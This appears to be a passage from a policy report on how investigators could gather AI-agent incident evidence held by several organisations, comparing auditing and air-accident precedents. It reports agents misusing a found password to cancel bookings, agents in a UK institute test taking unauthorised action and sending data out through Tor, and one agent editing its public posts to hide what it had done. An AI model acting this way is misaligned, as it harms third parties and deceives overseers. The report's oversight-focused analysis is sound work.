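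| Freight company | What the developer has on file | Reports it chose to send | A sample, for its own certifier | Nothing by right | Nothing unless it signs too |
| Host | Nothing by right | Nothing by right | What it gave the freight company | Nothing by right | Nothing unless it signs too |
| Supplier | Nothing by right | Nothing by right | What it gave the freight company | Nothing by right | Nothing unless it signs too |
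| Port | What it published or sent the developer | Reports it chose to send | A complaint, if it makes one | Nothing by right | What it published |

Even the best of these arrangements couldn't establish who left the password in the settings. AAL-3 would let the investigator test thoroughly whether the model tends to misuse passwords it finds. But if the developer blamed the connector, the investigator couldn't check that claim. An investigator who sees only one company's evidence may also give too much weight to the causes it can reveal.

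Certification could cover several of the organisations, but each would have its own certifier with a duty of confidentiality, and nobody would combine the findings. Other laws might help. For example, German police could seize the freight company's records, but they would be looking for a crime and might not share what they found with an auditor.

### Who held the records in the UK institute's incident

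The evidence was split in a similar way in a real case in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had the transcripts because it was running the agents. Its security team also had the alert that exposed the problem by showing data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

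The code-sharing platform GitHub hosted the accounts the agents used and the malicious code one of them submitted. GitHub worked with the institute to notify users the agents had interacted with. A file-transfer service that an agent used to contact people may have had further records. Anthropic and OpenAI, which built the models, presumably held the training records that might explain the agents' behaviour.

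After someone challenged its code, one agent edited its earlier public posts on GitHub to make them look harmless. Anyone who visited the page later would have seen the edited version, but the institute's transcripts presumably recorded the change. Investigators need both the page and the transcripts to establish what GitHub users had read and when.

AISI said it would continue investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI and was working out the scope of an outside review with METR. AISI had some advantages over an ordinary investigator because it ran the agents itself and already worked with both developers.

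### Contracts and confidentiality

Brundage and colleagues describe the agreements that give outsiders access to AI developers as tailor-made. A contract generally binds only the organisations that sign it, so a developer's contract with its auditor wouldn't oblige a port in Brazil to provide evidence. Other contracts in the chain might still help. For example, the freight company might be entitled to its own server logs from the host, which it could then choose to pass on.

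According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in September that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. The public may not know every organisation that holds evidence. Wijk and colleagues left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to find relevant transcripts, because those terms named outside services that nobody had publicly connected to the attack.

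Ezell and colleagues warn that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent even companies that want to cooperate from sharing logs with investigators, or from keeping the logs at all. Uncertainty about liability also discourages companies from documenting incidents. When they wrote, no dedicated, secure system existed for comprehensive incident reporting, so organisations couldn't easily share sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought.

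Rivalry between developers makes this harder. Suppose the freight company had used one developer's model to plan bookings and a competitor's model to check them. An investigator would want to compare the two models' chains of thought to see why the checker approved the cancellations, but each developer would worry that the other could learn how its model reasons. METR's confidentiality rules are meant to prevent such leaks, and even a secure enclave could compare the logs only in ways that both developers had approved.

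### Matching the records and keeping them

Even if all five organisations handed over their logs, the investigator would still have to work out which entries described the same action. The developer and the freight company might identify the same request by different numbers. The port might see only an internet address that hundreds of the host's customers share.

Timestamps help match records across organisations only if their clocks agree. If the port's system handles 50 requests a second and its clock could be up to three seconds ahead of or behind the freight company's, each of the agent's actions could match about 300 requests. If each request carried a unique number through every system, only one would match. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs with timestamps and with identifiers for the user, the session and the model, but companies can use these identifiers to match each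 other's logs only if they share them or record how they correspond. Even one company's records can lack exact times, as OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack did.

Investigators also need to know which version of the model was running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an agent's behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Without it, an investigator may spend weeks testing a model that the developer has changed since the accident.

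In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that signs of an incident can be spread across partners, cloud providers and downstream developers, and no single organisation sees them all. They found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting, and no agreement on when one incident ends and another begins. If the agent had cancelled bookings at three ports, one company might record three incidents and another only one.

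Meanwhile, companies are deleting records of customers' use. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing by default for some customers.

Thirty days can pass quickly when a complaint has to go through several organisations. The port might take a week to trace the logins to the host's address. The host might take another two weeks to pass the complaint to the freight company. The freight company might then take 13 days to work out that its agent was responsible. By the time the freight company asked the developer for the chain of thought, 34 days would have passed and the developer could have deleted it.

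Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how fast it decays, and advise investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. Data in a chip's memory may last only for a single request, and the full text the model was working from usually disappears when the request ends, unless someone logged it. Training data and weights last longest, but the developer usually has them.

People may also remove evidence for good reasons. The UK institute and GitHub took down what the agent had left behind, some of which other agents had already been reusing. A later investigator would depend on whoever had kept copies. Transcripts can have unintended gaps too. Wijk and colleagues attribute some of the gaps in theirs to resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents ran.

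### Publication and borders

Each company can usually decide which of its records the public sees. On August 10, 2026, US congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI with questions about its models' security incidents and asked for logs. OpenAI replied on August 31 without releasing the logs. It referred him to its own publications and to the work of METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had been able to redact.

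This gets worse when several companies can each remove findings they consider confidential. Suppose an investigator finds that the supplier shipped the connector with a password, that the freight company ignored a warning about it, and that the model had misused passwords in earlier tests. If each company removed its own part, the public would learn only that the agent had cancelled some bookings. A fair rule would let companies withhold passwords and trade secrets, but not their part in the sequence of events.

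Legal duties to investigate don't necessarily lead to publication either. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires an investigation after a serious incident but doesn't specifically require AI system providers to report the result. The EU's Code calls for more structured reporting from developers of the most advanced models.

National authorities can generally compel evidence only from organisations within their jurisdiction. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* gives the example of the scandal over sexual images made with xAI's Grok. Indonesia banned the tool, Britain's regulator demanded answers and California's attorney general invoked state law, but none could act for the others.

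Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In the port example, a similar subpoena might produce the developer's logs, but an American state would find it much harder to get records from Hamburg or Bengaluru. Police can request foreign evidence under treaties, which often takes months, but private auditors can't use those treaties.

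Moving the evidence can also cause legal problems. The port's booking records might contain the names of drivers and customers, and data protection law might restrict who can receive them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, describes handling such issues across jurisdictions as an open legal and technical question.

### Group audits under ISA 600

Financial auditors regularly combine evidence from many organisations. A multinational may own 50 subsidiaries in 20 countries, and each subsidiary keeps its own books. Under ISA 600, the international standard for auditing groups, one lead auditor plans the work and can use other auditors, known as component auditors, to examine some of the subsidiaries. The lead auditor instructs them, evaluates their findings and takes full responsibility for the opinion on the whole group.

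An AI investigation could likewise have a lead investigator. If the freight company and the developer each accepted a different firm to examine their records, the lead investigator could instruct both firms and compare their results. Fewer people would also see any one company's secrets.

But ISA 600 works mainly because the parent company controls its subsidiaries and can order them to give the auditor access to their records. In the port example, nobody controls all five organisations. The closest match in accounting is a company in which the group owns only a minority stake. Under the standard, the auditor may not get full access to such a company and may have to rely on other information, such as its published accounts. In the port example, public information such as a press release would be a poor substitute for the port's server logs.

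Borders also cause trouble in financial auditing. For years, Chinese authorities kept American regulators from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. China agreed to inspections in 2022, after Congress passed a law that could have forced the companies off American exchanges. A government can therefore get evidence from another country if it controls access to a valuable market and is willing to threaten to withdraw it.

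### Service-organisation reports

Companies that rely on outside services often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a provider's controls over matters such as security. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

The provider may have its own suppliers, which the report can cover in one of two ways. Under the inclusive method, the accountant also examines the supplier's relevant controls, and the supplier must cooperate and vouch for its part in writing. Under the carve-out method, the report excludes the supplier's controls, discloses the exclusion, and lists the controls that the provider assumes the supplier has.

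AI auditors could easily adopt the carve-out rule. In a report on the freight company's agent, they would then have to state that nobody had checked the connector or the host and that the company was assuming the supplier had removed all passwords, so readers would at least know what to ask next.

The inclusive method is closer to what an investigator needs, but suppliers can refuse to take part, and a large cloud provider has little reason to let each customer's accountant in. SOC 2 reports also cover controls over a period, not the events of one night. An auditor could correctly find that the host monitored its servers well last year without showing who logged in before the cancellations. The report wouldn't cover the port, which isn't anyone's supplier in this example. The port might not see the report either, since companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who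 agree to keep them confidential.

### The party system for air accidents

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) invites organisations with relevant expertise to join the investigation as parties. They may include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part by law. The parties' engineers work with NTSB staff in groups that gather facts about, for example, the engines or the flight recorders.

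The NTSB stays in charge of the investigation. It can subpoena records, and it decides when to release information. Parties can propose findings, but they take no part in the board's analysis of the cause. Lawyers and insurers can't represent them, and nobody can use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. These rules make it easier for companies to be frank.

The NTSB can also punish parties that break the rules. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a panel that blew out of an aircraft in flight, because Boeing discussed non-public details with reporters.

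This arrangement fits the port example best because each organisation could contribute its expertise without controlling the conclusion. The developer could explain the model's reasoning, the supplier could explain its connector, and both would see evidence that no ordinary auditor could show them. A treaty also covers air-accident investigations that cross borders. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated can send representatives.

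AI investigators have no such treaty, and American law gives no comparable body the job of investigating AI accidents. They also have no equivalent of the flight recorder, a legally required device that stores many measurements on one timeline and is built to survive a crash. AI logs are scattered across companies, each of which chose what to record.

Two other differences could cause trouble even with a new law. The parties to an AI investigation might include direct competitors, who could learn more from the chains of thought of each other's models than an airline learns from an engine maker's drawings. NTSB investigations often take one to two years, and a developer might replace the model several times in that period. An AI investigator would need to publish urgent findings much earlier, as the NTSB sometimes does with safety recommendations.

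### New York City's hiring-tool rule

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only one of the four precedents written for automated decision tools. An employer that uses such a tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

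The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial and ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. A small employer may have too few applicants for these figures to be meaningful, so the city's rules let the auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

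Pooling solves a real problem and shows that competitors can give sensitive data to one auditor. It works because all the employers use the same tool and can supply the same few facts about each applicant. By contrast, the five organisations in the port example have completely different kinds of records, and an investigator would have to link them one action at a time.

An average can also hide a single bad case, which is usually what an incident investigator is looking for. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women, and each selects 50 men. Nine of them select 50 women, but the tenth selects only 20. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, a ratio of 0.94, while the ratio at the tenth employer is 0.4.

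Few employers seem to have published audits. In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law applies only to tools that largely replace or strongly influence human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

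Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. One reason was that auditors had trouble getting data, even though pooling evidence was permitted.

Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A rule for AI incidents would need an enforcer that checks whether companies have handed over their evidence, instead of waiting for complaints from people who may not know the evidence exists.

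### Identifiers and shared records

Several newer proposals would make AI incidents easier to trace. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests agent identifiers, which would show other systems that they are dealing with an AI agent and which one it is. In the port case, an identifier could have led investigators straight to the freight company and saved weeks. But an agent that is misusing an administrator's password might leave out its identifier, so it would be safer for the host to attach one to everything the agent sends.

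Faster reporting could preserve evidence that might otherwise be deleted. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends reporting serious incidents to the responsible authority and the provider at the same time. It also points out that deployers' records may reveal failures that a provider's tests didn't anticipate. If the port had alerted the developer on the first day, the developer could have kept its logs. But the port would first have had to know that an AI agent was involved and whose model it used.

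Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template that would make reports from different companies easier to compare. They also note that mature high-risk industries systematically track near misses, while AI has no widely used system for this. If another port had caught the agent trying the same password a month earlier, a shared record of near misses might have prevented the accident.

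A public record can't replace the logs, however. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is a shared collection of public reports of agent failures, with 336 records in its main dataset. Its authors hope that developers will use it to design better tests. A report must meet the registry's standard of evidence to be included, but not every claim in it has necessarily been confirmed. The authors disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. An investigator could use the registry to look for similar accidents, but not to find out what happened in a new one.

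### An incident board

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. It could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, only clearly defined events would trigger an investigation, investigators would have to keep to the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information. One agency would take the lead so that companies didn't face several investigations at once.

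The idea has some support in Congress. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on one such bill in November. An earlier board shows why the details matter a lot. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022, studied major hacking incidents but had no subpoena power. It still produced a detailed report on a 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service, using information from Microsoft and organisations the hackers targeted. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

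A voluntary board can therefore combine evidence from several organisations when they cooperate. In the port accident, the port wants answers and might help, but the supplier would have good reason to refuse if it had left the password in its software. Subpoena power would matter most when an organisation has evidence it wants to hide.

States could start with a more limited step, such as the framework proposed for Utah's AI sandbox, a programme for supervised trials. StateScoop reports that companies in the sandbox would pledge to publish the findings of investigations. They would know the terms before an accident, when they have less reason to argue about them. But the pledge would bind only companies in the programme, and victims would usually be outside the programme.

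An American board would also need help from other governments. In the port example, it could compel the developer in California to provide evidence, but it would probably have to ask authorities in Germany, Ireland, India and Brazil for the rest. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), a report from the think tank The Future Society finds existing ways of sharing information about such risks and responding to them inadequate, and proposes six pillars of international infrastructure. The Future Society's report also recommends a legal right of access to incident data, according to *The Law of Stop*.

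International cooperation would also need a trigger. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argue that triggers work only if it is clear who can access what data at each stage. On the morning after the accident, the port would know that someone had cancelled 400 bookings. It might take a month to establish that an AI agent had done it. If the trigger depended on that fact, the developer could have deleted the agent's reasoning before cooperation began.
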